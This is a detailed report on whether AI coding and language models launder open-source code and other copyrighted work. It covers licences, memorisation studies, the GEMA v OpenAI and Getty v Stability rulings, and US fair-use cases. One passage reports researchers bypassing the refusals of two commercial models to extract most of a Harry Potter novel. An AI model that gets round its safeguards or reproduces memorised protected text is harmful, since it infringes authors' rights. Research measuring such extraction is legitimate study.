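# Copyright laundering through AI models, and whether enforcement favours large rights holders

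## What copyright laundering means and where the charge comes from

Copyright laundering is a critics' term for using an AI model to turn protected work into output that appears free of the original's licence. Most of the argument is about software. Programmers have published a great deal of source code under licences that let anyone reuse it on stated conditions, and AI companies have trained their models on that code. A developer can now ask a model for a function or a whole program and get working code with no author's name or licence conditions attached. Critics say the original conditions should still apply. The companies generally reply that a model learns from code much as a person does, and that its output is new.

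People who make this complaint usually add that the law will allow the practice when the code belongs to volunteers but stop it when someone does the same to a large company's product. Under such asymmetric enforcement, the company would get the conduct stopped or be paid for it, and the open-source community would get neither.

The word "laundering" implies that code still belongs to its first author after passing through a model, just as stolen money stays stolen however many accounts it passes through. People disagree about whether this is true of code, so this report uses the word only as a label.

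### What copyright covers

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. Under section 102 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, it does not cover any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation." The House committee that reported on the 1976 Act explained that copyright in software covers the expression a programmer adopts, but not the methods in the program.

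A short function from the video game Quake III Arena shows the difference between an idea and its expression. It uses a clever trick to compute one divided by the square root of a number much faster than the ordinary way. Anyone may use the trick, but the particular lines of source code, including a programmer's swearing comment, are expression. One can argue about whether so few lines would support a lawsuit.

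Section 106 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code gives a copyright owner several exclusive rights, including the rights to copy the work, distribute it to the public, and make derivative works, which are new works based on the old one, such as translations and abridgments. The Code's definition of a derivative work includes "any other form in which a work may be recast, transformed, or adapted", which is broad enough that translating a program line by line into another programming language appears to qualify too. Whoever makes a new version owns only what they added to it, so rewriting someone's code bit by bit does not remove the original copyright while the first author's expression remains.

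### What a licence adds

A licence is the owner's permission to do something that copyright would otherwise forbid. A contract is an exchange of promises. A document can be both. If a term is a condition of the permission, anyone who ignores it has no permission and infringes copyright. Breaking a term that is only a promise is a breach of contract. The owner can then usually claim less money and no lawyers' fees, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) explained in 2008.

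A US appeals court ruled on open-source licences in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over software for model railways. According to Creative Commons' *Jacobsen v Katzer*, the defendant had put the plaintiff's code into a commercial product without following the licence, and a lower court found no copyright claim because the licence was so broad. The appeals court disagreed and treated the terms as conditions. It also accepted that people who give code away have non-financial interests worth protecting. Stanford CIS (2008) listed among these telling later users which project wrote the software and making sure that the licence is passed on with it. The law firm Proskauer, in *Federal Circuit Says Open Source License Conditions Are Enforceable as Copyright Condition* (2008), thought the decision so significant because such rulings are rare.

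Open-source licences fall into two broad families, of which the permissive licences impose few conditions. The MIT licence, for example, lets anyone use, change and sell the code, including in closed products, provided that the copyright notice and the permission text "shall be included in all copies or substantial portions of the Software". So even the mildest common licence has a condition that a model's bare output will usually fail to meet, if copyright covers that output.

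Copyleft licences go further. The best known is the GNU General Public License (GPL), whose central condition reads "You must license the entire work, as a whole, under this License". A company that builds GPL code into a program and distributes the program must offer its customers the source code on the same terms. Some copyleft licences are milder, such as the Mozilla licence, which applies this duty only to the files that came from the original project. Activists call copyleft a judo move because it uses the owner's power to forbid copying to guarantee that everybody may share.

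Version 3 of the GPL defines modifying a work as copying or adapting it "in a fashion requiring copyright permission", so its conditions don't apply to uses that need no permission. AI companies can therefore concede that they trained on GPL code and still deny that they owe anything under the licence.

### Fair use

Fair use is the US rule under which some unlicensed copying is lawful. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of it was taken, and the effect on its market. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Fair Use Index* explains how courts tend to apply them. A use is more likely to qualify if it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new for a further purpose and does not substitute for the original. Copying from a novel is less likely to qualify than copying from a technical article. Taking a whole work counts against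 the user, though courts have sometimes allowed it. No set number of words or lines is safe to copy, and because fair use is a defence, the person who copied has to prove it.

### How a model learns to write code

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into lists of numbers. Microsoft (2023) described the training in a comment that it and its subsidiary GitHub sent to the US Copyright Office. The model guesses a hidden token, and the computer checks the guess and adjusts the weights to make the next guess slightly better. To write code, the trained model predicts the next token from the developer's request and any code already in the file, adds it, and repeats. Microsoft concluded that the weights hold patterns and concepts and that a model does not recall text from its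 training materials. The model looks nothing up in a database, but if it predicts well enough, it can reproduce word for word a passage it has seen many times. Programmers call this memorisation. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had reproduced the Quake function, including its swearing, and programmers had been sharing that example for two years when Microsoft wrote its comment.

### Two practices under one name

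The Quake example belongs to one of two different practices. In this one, a developer asks for a routine, with no particular program in mind, and the model reproduces training data. The developer cannot tell, because the output comes without the original licence notice or with the wrong one. Copilot followed the Quake function with a licence that was not the GPL. In 2021, GitHub found that 473 of 453,780 suggestions repeated at least 60 words of training code, and most of those were stock text that many projects share. A lawyer handling such a case compares the output with the original code.

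In a directed rewrite, someone has an AI agent build a replacement for a particular program. The maintainer of chardet, a Python library, did this to release the library under a different licence. The new code may share almost no lines with the old, in which case the dispute is about what the agent saw while it worked and whether doing the same job counts as copying. Programmers have long guarded against such disputes with the clean-room method, in which people who have never seen the code rebuild a program from a description of its behaviour. The method makes it easier to prove that nobody copied, though copyright law does not require it.

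The early critics were mostly writing about the first practice, since the tools of 2021 completed functions and could not rebuild programs.

### Where the word came from

GitHub announced Copilot in June 2021, and on 30 June a developer known as eevee asked on Twitter how the tool was "not a form of laundering open source code into commercial works", given how much GPL code GitHub had trained it on. The copyright scholar Andrés Guadamuz quoted the tweet on his blog TechnoLlama, in *Is GitHub's Copilot potentially infringing copyright?*, and strongly disagreed. He argued that the matches between Copilot's output and existing code were too short and too ordinary to infringe copyright, and that without infringement there could be no breach of the GPL.

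A few days later the programmer Drew DeVault (2021), in *Is GitHub a derivative work of GPL'd software?*, discussed a suggestion in another tweet that Copilot could remove the GPL from a piece of code. He left the legal question open but noted that nearly 300 GitHub employees had used Copilot in their daily work. If Copilot's output derives from its training data, and that data included code under the AGPL, a variant of the GPL for software used over a network, then GitHub's users might be entitled to GitHub's own source code.

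A year later, DeVault was no longer neutral. In June 2022, as GitHub released Copilot to the public, DeVault (2022), in *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering*, accused the company of building a tool for the "large-scale laundering of free software into non-free software". He disclosed that he had founded a company that competes with GitHub. He argued that even permissive licences have conditions, that a model produced by running an algorithm over licensed code is a derivative work of that code, and that whatever people write with the model is subject to the same obligations. He accepted that a person who studies free software and applies the lessons owes nothing, but he regarded machine learning as reproducing patterns, not as learning in that sense. He also distinguished customers who receive GPL code by accident from those who deliberately prompt for it to get rid of the licence.

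DeVault's argument is weakest where it moves from the model to everything the model writes. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reported on the post in 2022, and a reader pointed out in the comments that "derivative work" is a term of copyright law that no licence can redefine, and that derivative status does not pass automatically from one work to the next. A piece of output may or may not derive from somebody's code, whatever the status of the model. The Quake function is visibly a copy, so no theory about models is needed to show where it came from. When output resembles no particular work, DeVault's conclusion depends wholly on his theory, and the statutory definition of a derivative work as one "based upon" earlier works does little to support it.

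### The question about Microsoft's own code

In *If Software is My Copilot, Who Programmed My Software?*, Bradley Kuhn (2022), policy fellow at the Software Freedom Conservancy, a US charity that defends copyleft, described a private exchange in June 2021. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, had said publicly that training on public data is fair use and that the output belongs to the person operating the tool. The Conservancy asked him and other Microsoft and GitHub representatives for legal authority and received none. It then asked why, if there were no licensing concerns on either side, Microsoft had not also trained Copilot on its own large code bases, such as Office. They had no immediate answer and promised one, but had not provided it by February 2022, when Kuhn published his account.

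Others took up the question. In July 2022 a developer on the mailing list of Gentoo (2022), a Linux distribution, called Microsoft's double standard about its own code the "killer argument". That October the satirical *A Modest License Violation Proposal* (2022), on Tyblog, proposed a service that would pretend to have a model. It would store whatever code it found, including leaked Windows source code, return the first rough match for a customer's prompt and call the lookup an algorithm. In the satire, Microsoft could not object without admitting that Copilot does the same.

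There are, however, ordinary reasons to leave private code out of a training set. A pseudonymous LWN reader, excors (2022), named several in *Not trained on MS closed source*: personal data, secret keys, the names of unannounced products, and algorithms that a company guards as trade secrets. GitHub had admitted that Copilot could on rare occasions repeat personal data from its training set. The reader also noticed that GitHub had included public code under restrictive licences and left out private code under permissive ones. It selected code by whether it was public and not by licence, as one would expect of a company that saw a privacy problem but no copyright problem.

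That explanation seems to me-too critics like an evasion, but it holds up fairly well.

A trade secret is typically a method, which copyright does not protect, so a company can lose one to a model that never copies a line. But the explanation partly supports the critics, because secret keys and personal data are at risk only if a model can reproduce what went into it.

In March 2026 GitHub announced that over the past year it had begun training on Microsoft employees' Copilot interactions, and that it would do the same with its own staff's. These interactions include snippets of the code an employee is working on, but training on them is still far from training on the stored source code of Office. GitHub confirmed in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that it does not train on the stored contents of anyone's private repositories.

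### The 2023 comment

Microsoft set out its full position in the same October 2023 comment to the Copyright Office. It argued that training is fair use and that any duty to obtain consent "would chill AI innovation". In its view, infringement can happen only when a particular output is substantially similar to an earlier work, and existing law provides a remedy when it does. Microsoft also asked the Office to make copyright available to people who create with AI tools, arguing that their products would otherwise lose commercial value.

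The Conservancy replied that December with *Reply Comment on Copyright Office Docket 2023-6*, written by Kuhn. According to its notice *SFC Responds to Big Tech's Disengenous Arguments* (2023), no other charity had raised copyleft or the GPL in the proceeding. Kuhn called Microsoft's position self-contradictory because the company had long favoured the strongest reading of copyright and now wanted an exception for its own new product. He compared Microsoft with free-software developers, who had spent years writing replacements for its closed systems. They would have finished much sooner with Microsoft's source code, but none of them told the Copyright Office that Microsoft's refusal to share it was chilling their innovation. In a footnote, he repeated the question about Microsoft's own code and said that Microsoft had still not answered it.

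On training alone, Microsoft's position is less contradictory than Kuhn made it out to be. Its argument covers works to which the AI developer has lawful access, and Microsoft does not publish the source of Windows or Office. It can consistently hold that anyone may train on code they may lawfully read, and that outsiders may not read the Windows source. Secrecy then protects Windows more than copyright does. Copyleft developers cannot rely on secrecy, because their licences oblige them to publish their source.

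Kuhn's charge is stronger when training and output are considered together. Under Microsoft's proposal, code's original licence conditions would no longer apply once it entered the training set, and users could attach new conditions to the output. Kuhn called this a "copyright washing machine", though the phrase leaves out Microsoft's concession that closely similar output can infringe. He also opposed a compromise in which AI companies would pay a set fee for a compulsory licence, because a company could then pay to avoid the duty to share, which was all a copyleft author had asked for.

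### Two claims that need different evidence

Critics tend to claim both that laundering is unlawful and that the law treats owners unequally, but either claim could be true without the other. Courts might hold that training is fair use for everybody's code. That rule would be equal, but it would mostly affect open-source authors, because theirs is the code available for training. Or generated copies might infringe no matter who owns the original, while only owners who can afford a lawsuit ever receive compensation.

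DeVault made the second claim in 2022, when he accused GitHub of counting on a scattered community being unable to match Microsoft's money in court. Some programmers did sue over Copilot later that year. Microsoft used the same reasoning in its own defence, telling the Copyright Office that legal uncertainty would hurt small AI companies most because they cannot afford to litigate fair use.

The unanswered question about Office settles neither claim, because it concerns a company's choice about its own files and involved no court or legislator. Statutes and rulings can settle whether laundering is lawful. Unequal treatment is harder to establish, because it requires comparing the outcomes of paired cases in which people used a model in much the same way, once on a company's work and once on an open-source project's.

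## Whether a model contains the works it was trained on

Microsoft told the Copyright Office that a model does not recall its training texts. Researchers have tested this claim and found it true of most training material, but not all. The exceptions matter in law because, if the weights contain a copy of somebody's program, a company that publishes the model is also distributing that program, even if no user ever asks for it. If the weights contain no copy, the program's author can object only to the use of the code in training or to particular outputs.

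### Why models memorise some passages

Researchers cannot fully explain why a model memorises one passage and not another, as Cooper, Lemley and colleagues acknowledged in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). Repetition is the best-established cause, since each time a passage recurs in training, the weights are adjusted to make the model slightly more likely to predict it.

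GitHub's 2021 study of Copilot found 41 real recitations of training code after excluding duplicates and stock text, or about one for every ten weeks that a developer used the tool. All 41 appeared in at least ten different files of public code, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. The most repeated was the text of the GPL, which occurred more than 700,000 times in the training data and which Copilot once suggested as the start of an empty file. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) reports that frequent snippets were much more likely to be memorised, with odds ratios of 3.2 and 8.9 in two comparisons, but that the models had also memorised some unique snippets.

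How much a model memorises also depends on its size. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) compared two models trained on identical data and found that the one with 7 billion weights memorised up to 50% less code word for word than the one with 32 billion. Developers can reduce memorisation to some extent by removing duplicates from the data before training.

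Distinctive wording matters more as evidence that a model memorised a text than as a cause of memorisation. A model may produce a standard programming loop it never memorised, because there is hardly any other way to write one, but chance does not explain a fifty-word match with someone's distinctive prose.

### How researchers measure it

The usual test takes 100 tokens of a text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. A single try proves little, because a model normally picks each token partly at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues therefore calculated how often the test would succeed. They ran the text through the model once, read off the probability it gave to each correct token in light of everything before it, and multiplied the 50 probabilities together:

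p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, p is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and someone who repeats the prompt will get the exact passage about once in 200 tries. At 99% per token, p is about 60%, and at 50% it is less than one in a quadrillion. So p is tiny unless the model gives almost every correct token a very high probability, which hardly ever happens with text it has not memorised. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, a model from Meta's downloadable Llama family reached 35%, or about one try in three.

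A model can reproduce a short passage without having memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that a match is not evidence of memorisation until one knows how often the model would produce comparable text it never saw. The paper tested OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, on Wikipedia passages. When the continuation was ten tokens long, the model completed 7.5% of the training passages exactly. It completed passages from outside its training data about a quarter as often, so roughly 24% of the apparent memorisation was predictable text.

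For long passages, the same comparison works in the opposite direction and can reveal memorised text that nobody would ever see in an output. On 50-token passages from books, the researchers could show that a Llama model had memorised a text even where the chance of extracting it was as low as 10⁻²⁷. They proposed calling memorisation "extractable" only when a user could also obtain the text within a realistic number of attempts. A lawyer has to treat memorisation and extractability as separate findings, since the weights may hold a text that the model will never output.

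### Code

For years there was less evidence on code than on books. In 2024, a test of 14 popular models found that even the best performers produced code strikingly similar to existing open-source code in 0.88% to 2.01% of cases. Most of the models failed to give accurate licence information for it, particularly when the licence was copyleft. Similarity alone is hard to interpret, however. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) points out that developers of code models seldom disclose their training data, and that comparing text may not separate memorised code from code the model worked out, because programmers can write the same function in many ways.

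Meeus and colleagues, most of them at Meta, got round this by using four models whose developers had published the training data and versions from before and after a stage of training. They drew up to 5,000 functions from each set of training code, in five programming languages, and kept only those with logic an author might reasonably want to protect. They gave both versions of a model the opening of each function and some of the code before it, and had them write the rest. They counted a function as memorised only if the later version wrote it nearly word for word and the earlier one did not.

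Between 0.3% and 1.0% of the functions passed the full test. On one set of Python code, the largest model wrote near-copies of 1.6% of the functions, but its earlier version had already copied 1.2%, and only 0.5% passed the full test. These figures may well be too low, because some of the earlier versions had already been trained on the same code, and the method leaves out whatever they had already memorised. In a training set with a million functions like these, a rate of 0.5% would come to 5,000 functions.

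The researchers also looked for generated functions that did the same thing as the original but were written differently. They had an AI agent run both functions on the same inputs and compare the results. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions behaved like the original although the text differed, and again the earlier version had failed to match them. In one case the model reproduced values that a programmer had hard-coded for particular cities, inside a completely restructured function. Text comparison missed 92% of the functions that the agent flagged. Some of these matches may reflect better programming ability rather than memorisation, since the later versions had trained on more code of every kind. Many of these functions would be weak grounds for a copyright lawsuit, though they would worry the owner of a trade secret.

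All four of these are open research models. For commercial models, the best evidence comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects, each paired with a human programmer's fix. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote one project's fix from a short fragment of the task description, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

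These fixes are only a few lines long, and programmers have discussed this benchmark so widely that its contents are probably repeated across the web. OpenAI was also looking for contamination, not estimating how common it is. On a newer benchmark, no model could produce a complete fix word for word. So the experiment shows that leading commercial models retain specific code from open-source projects, but not how much they retain.

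### Books

The figures are far higher for some books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated through file-sharing and was used by several developers for training. The researchers slid their 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and recorded the share of the text they could extract.

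Most models had memorised almost nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 on average, the kind of figure that lets defendants call memorisation a rare bug. But the same model had memorised *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel almost completely. For 43% of *Harry Potter*, a user who supplied the preceding words would get the exact continuation at least half the time. When the model was given only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and left to continue from its own output, it regenerated nearly the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

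By contrast, the researchers extracted less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta over its training, from any model. As a check, they tried books published after the Llama models had finished training and extracted only copyright notices and popular quotations.

Companies that sell access to a model add safeguards against this, such as filters that block matching output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such products in August and September 2025. They supplied the beginning of a book, asked the model to continue, and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 77% of the first *Harry Potter* book and Grok 3 produced 70%, without the researchers having to bypass any safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused the opening request until the researchers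 bypassed their safeguards. Claude then produced 96% of the book, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4%. The Gemini run cost $2.44. The models reproduced none of a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of them to have trained on it.

The researchers used different settings for each product, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the companies. Most attempts recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers chose mainly books that earlier work had found to be heavily memorised.

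Cooper, Lemley and colleagues concluded that class actions are poorly suited to memorisation claims, because each author must show that a particular model memorised a particular book. The owner of a worldwide bestseller can probably show this, but a little-known novelist or the maintainer of an obscure software library probably cannot, however much the model learned from their work.

### A model made to contain Linux

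One programmer built a model to settle the question by example. *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, a post on the forum of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), describes a small model with 5 million weights that memorised the source code of version 1.0 of the Linux kernel, released in 1994 under the GPL, and prints it. The OSI, which maintains the standard definition of open source, was drafting a definition of open-source AI that allowed developers to ignore the licences on their training data. The programmer published the weights under the MIT licence and pointed out that they complied fully with the draft.

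He called the model a compressed representation of the kernel and asked whether he could also drop 5% of a GPL program's files, compress the rest into an archive and relicense that. Nobody responded to the example at first, so he added another, reporting that OpenAI's GPT-4o had reproduced a file from the modern Linux kernel.

The example shows that a model's weights can contain a work even though they are only numbers, just as a compressed archive can. It proves little about general-purpose models, which train on far more text than they could store. The model in the example had only one small body of code to learn and was built to repeat it. For a general-purpose model, researchers have to measure which works it retains and how much of each.

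### Munich and London

In November 2025, two European courts ruled a week apart on whether a model's weights are a copy of the works it was trained on. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA. According to Meese (2025), *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, the court held that memorising lyrics in the model is an act of reproduction, and that delivering them to a user is another.

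The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) translated the Munich court's central finding as "The song lyrics at issue are reproducibly fixed in the models." The court thought it was enough that the lyrics came out without deceptive prompting, and that it did not need to establish in detail how memorisation works. The evidence resembled the researchers' test, with the probabilities of the memorised tokens "often close to 100%", according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

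OpenAI relied on an exception in EU law for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them automatically. The court accepted that the exception covers assembling a training set, but not that it covers memorisation, because a copy that stays in the finished model serves no further analysis. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. The judges acknowledged that a developer cannot easily remove a text from a trained model, but they still held the developer responsible for solving the problem. In *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, Bird & Bird expects this to mean filters, licences or retraining.

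The English High Court had reached a different result on 4 November, when the picture agency Getty Images lost most of its case against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its main claim during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability trained the model in Britain, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. That left a claim of secondary infringement, which means importing or dealing in an article that one has reason to believe is an "infringing copy".

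The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed that a model could be an "article" although it is intangible. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it was not a copy. Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025) explains that training on Getty's pictures had changed the model's weights, but the weights had never stored the pictures' visual information.

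The German and British rulings on model weights conflict less than The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* suggested. Getty never set out to prove that Stable Diffusion contained its pictures. As Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) explains, Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy even so, because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. In rejecting that argument, the judge described copying as including a work's "storage in any medium", so a model that demonstrably stores a song or a program could meet her description. She had no evidence comparable to the lyrics that the model in the Munich case produced on request.

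Some lawyers think the Munich court went too far. Wyczik objected in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the legal blog The IPKat, that the court had treated incidental memorisation as copying, stretched the word "reproduction" far beyond its intended scope and undermined the exception for data mining. The worry is reasonable if courts extend the ruling to every trace that training leaves in the weights, including those detectable only by statistical analysis. It has less force for lyrics that any user could obtain by asking. The copyright scholar Andrés Guadamuz found parts of the court's reasoning helpful and others unconvincing in TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, and expected an appeal.

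Hogan Lovells lists appeals in both cases as pending. OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court, which could refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which she said had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" (Tobitt, Press Gazette, 2025).

Even a victory for Getty might be narrow. Taylor Wessing (2026) noted that the weights enter Britain only when someone downloads the model. The web version runs on servers abroad, so the ruling would presumably not cover it.

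The same thing would happen in the United States if courts there treated weights as copies, which they have so far been reluctant to do. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues estimated conservatively that people had downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times. Each download could then count as distributing *Harry Potter*, unless fair use covered it, and a court could order the developer to destroy the model. A company whose model had memorised just as much but stayed on its own servers would face less legal risk. The researchers saw no good policy reason for treating open-weight models more harshly. The theory would also restrain the largest AI companies less than its supporters might hope, because most of those companies keep their best weights private.

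### Whether the GPL applies to a model trained on GPL code

DeVault's claim that a model trained on free software is a derivative work leads to the theory that a model trained on GPL code must itself be under the GPL. On this theory, the weights contain protected expression from the code, so they are a copy or a derivative work of it. Anyone who distributes the model must therefore follow the licence, which requires the whole work to be licensed under the GPL.

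The toy Linux model easily passes all three steps, and a court would probably disregard its MIT label. Each step is difficult for an ordinary model to pass.

A program's copyright holders would first have to show that the model retained a substantial part of the program, because training on it is not enough. The measurements suggest that this will be true of a small minority of code, much of it so widely copied that its origin is hard to trace. Even then, the copy inside the model might be fair use, or fall under an exception in another country, in which case the GPL's conditions would not apply.

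Another difficulty is that the GPL requires sharing source code only when software is distributed. A company that runs its model on its own servers and sells access does not distribute the weights, so the theory would apply to a company that gives its weights away but not to GitHub's Copilot. Only the AGPL, which has a rule for software used over a network, might apply to a hosted model.

The last step, requiring the developer to release the model under a copyleft licence, may be the hardest. A model that had memorised passages under two incompatible copyleft licences could not be released under both. Courts can order a developer who breaks the GPL's conditions to stop or to pay, but they do not normally make a company publish its product under a licence it never agreed to.

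Shuji Sado, who writes on open-source licensing, surveyed this theory in November 2025 and found no court that had held a trained model to be under the GPL because of its training data. Terms.Law's *Training on open source code* (2025) repeats that finding and adds that the OSI, the Free Software Foundation (which publishes the GPL) and the Software Freedom Conservancy were all cautious about pushing for a precedent. Their caution is understandable, since a loss would leave every copyleft author with a ruling against them.

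Others would rather write new licences. *The Case for Contextual Copyleft*, by Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, proposes one that expressly extends copyleft from training data to the resulting model. The draft Total Reciprocity Public License defines the weights as a derivative work. In *Total Reciprocity Public License (TRPL v1.0)*, a post on an OSI mailing list, Sado (2025) replied that if weights are not a derivative work under a country's copyright law, such a term cannot be enforced there as a copyright condition. The licensor could still try to enforce it as a contract, but a company that collected the code from a public website may reply that it never accepted one.

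## Whether copying works to train a model is lawful

A company has to copy code to train a model on it. Its engineers make copies when they download the files, clean them and feed them to the training program, whether or not the finished weights retain any of the code. In the United States, this copying infringes copyright unless the owner has permitted it or fair use covers it. Some other countries have statutory exceptions for it.

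The US Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that some AI training may qualify as fair use and some may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026). The courts had not settled the question as of 5 November 2026, according to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Most of the courts' reasoning so far comes from three lawsuits, none of which is about software.

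### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Many American lawyers look up court decisions on Westlaw, a database that Thomson Reuters owns. The decisions are public, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes. Each headnote summarises a single point of law, usually in no more than 800 characters, and links to the relevant passage.

Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross Intelligence to build a rival. Lawyers typed questions in plain English, and the software, which was not a generative model, picked out relevant passages from about ten million court opinions.

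To train it, Ross needed examples of questions paired with good answers. Westlaw refused to license its headnotes to a competitor, according to the ABA Journal. Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from a company called LegalEase. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The memo writers took thousands of their questions from Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross therefore got Westlaw's editors' wording and their judgment about which passage answers which question.

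Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed its service in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, largely refused in 2023 to decide the case without a jury, but he changed his mind in February 2025. Thomson Reuters claimed that Ross had infringed 21,787 headnotes. Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 whose text the memo questions closely resembled, and Bibas went through them one by one. For 2,243 he found the copying so plain that no reasonable juror could deny it, and he ruled that this copying was not fair use. He left the rest for trial.

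The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed that ruling on 29 September 2026, in the first decision by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote that despite Ross's talk of the future of legal AI, this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, its executives hoped customers would use it as a substitute, and some law firms switched.

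### The two rulings on generative models

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled within days of each other on companies that trained language models on books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the maker of the Claude models had bought and scanned printed books but had also downloaded millions of pirated ones to keep in a permanent library. Judge William Alsup held that training was fair use but keeping the pirated library was not. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) called this split somewhat nuanced. Anthropic later settled the claims over the pirated copies.

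In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over the training of Llama. Meta had downloaded a pirated collection in 2022 and decided in spring 2023 to train on it, after staff had escalated the question of licensing to Mark Zuckerberg. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. The thirteen authors lost because they brought no meaningful evidence of harm to their market, and the ruling applies only to them.

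### How judges applied the four factors

In this table, "for" means that the judge counted the factor in favour of fair use.

| Ruling | Purpose | Nature of the work | Amount taken | Market effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross, trial court (2025) | against | for | for | against | not fair use |
| Ross, Third Circuit (2026) | against | slightly for | against | against | not fair use |
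| Bartz, training (2025) | for | against | for | for | fair use |
| Bartz, pirated library (2025) | against | against | against | against | not fair use |
| Kadrey, training (2025) | for | against | for | for, on the evidence offered | fair use |

The judges disagreed most about what training is for. Ross told the appeals court that its use was "spectacularly transformative" because customers never saw a headnote, Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025) reported. The Third Circuit accepted that training was an intermediate step that "arguably" made a slight difference. But Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a service that does the same, so the court called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best".

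Ross relied on two groups of earlier cases, and *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains why neither helped. The first concerned Google's scanning of whole libraries to build a search tool, which people do not use as a substitute for reading and which can lead them to buy the book. In the second, courts allowed software companies to copy a program when they had no other way to reach its unprotected functions or make another program work with it. Ross could have written its questions from ten million free opinions but used headnotes because that was easier, and the court said that "ease is not a justification for copying."

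Alsup and Chhabria both found training a language model highly transformative, because novels are for reading and a model writes new text on any subject. Their conclusion is compatible with the Third Circuit's if the test is what the finished product does. A GPL-licensed photo editor edits photos, whereas a model trained on its code writes software, which looks like a different purpose. Libraries are a harder case because programmers publish them for other programmers to build on, and a coding assistant meets the same need when it writes a function that a programmer would otherwise have imported. A widely used library's developer could make an argument much like Thomson Reuters'.

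**Nature of the work.** This factor helped Ross slightly because headnotes are largely factual. It helped the authors in both California cases because books are expressive, but not enough to change the result. Software is functional, so the factor will usually favour whoever copied it, as it did in 2021, when the Supreme Court decided that Google could reuse part of Oracle's Java code. Whether the code belongs to a company or to volunteers should make no difference.

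Bibas had counted the amount taken in Ross's favour because none of the headnotes reached the public. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit quotes him as asking how much the copier had made "accessible to a public". The Third Circuit asked instead whether Ross took more than it needed. Ross pointed out that it had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court replied that each headnote is a complete work and that Ross had needed none of them because the opinions were freely available.

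Anthropic and Meta had copied entire books, and both judges accepted this because a model learns better from whole texts. A company that trains on code also copies whole files, so whether that copying counts against it will depend largely on whether a court accepts its purpose.

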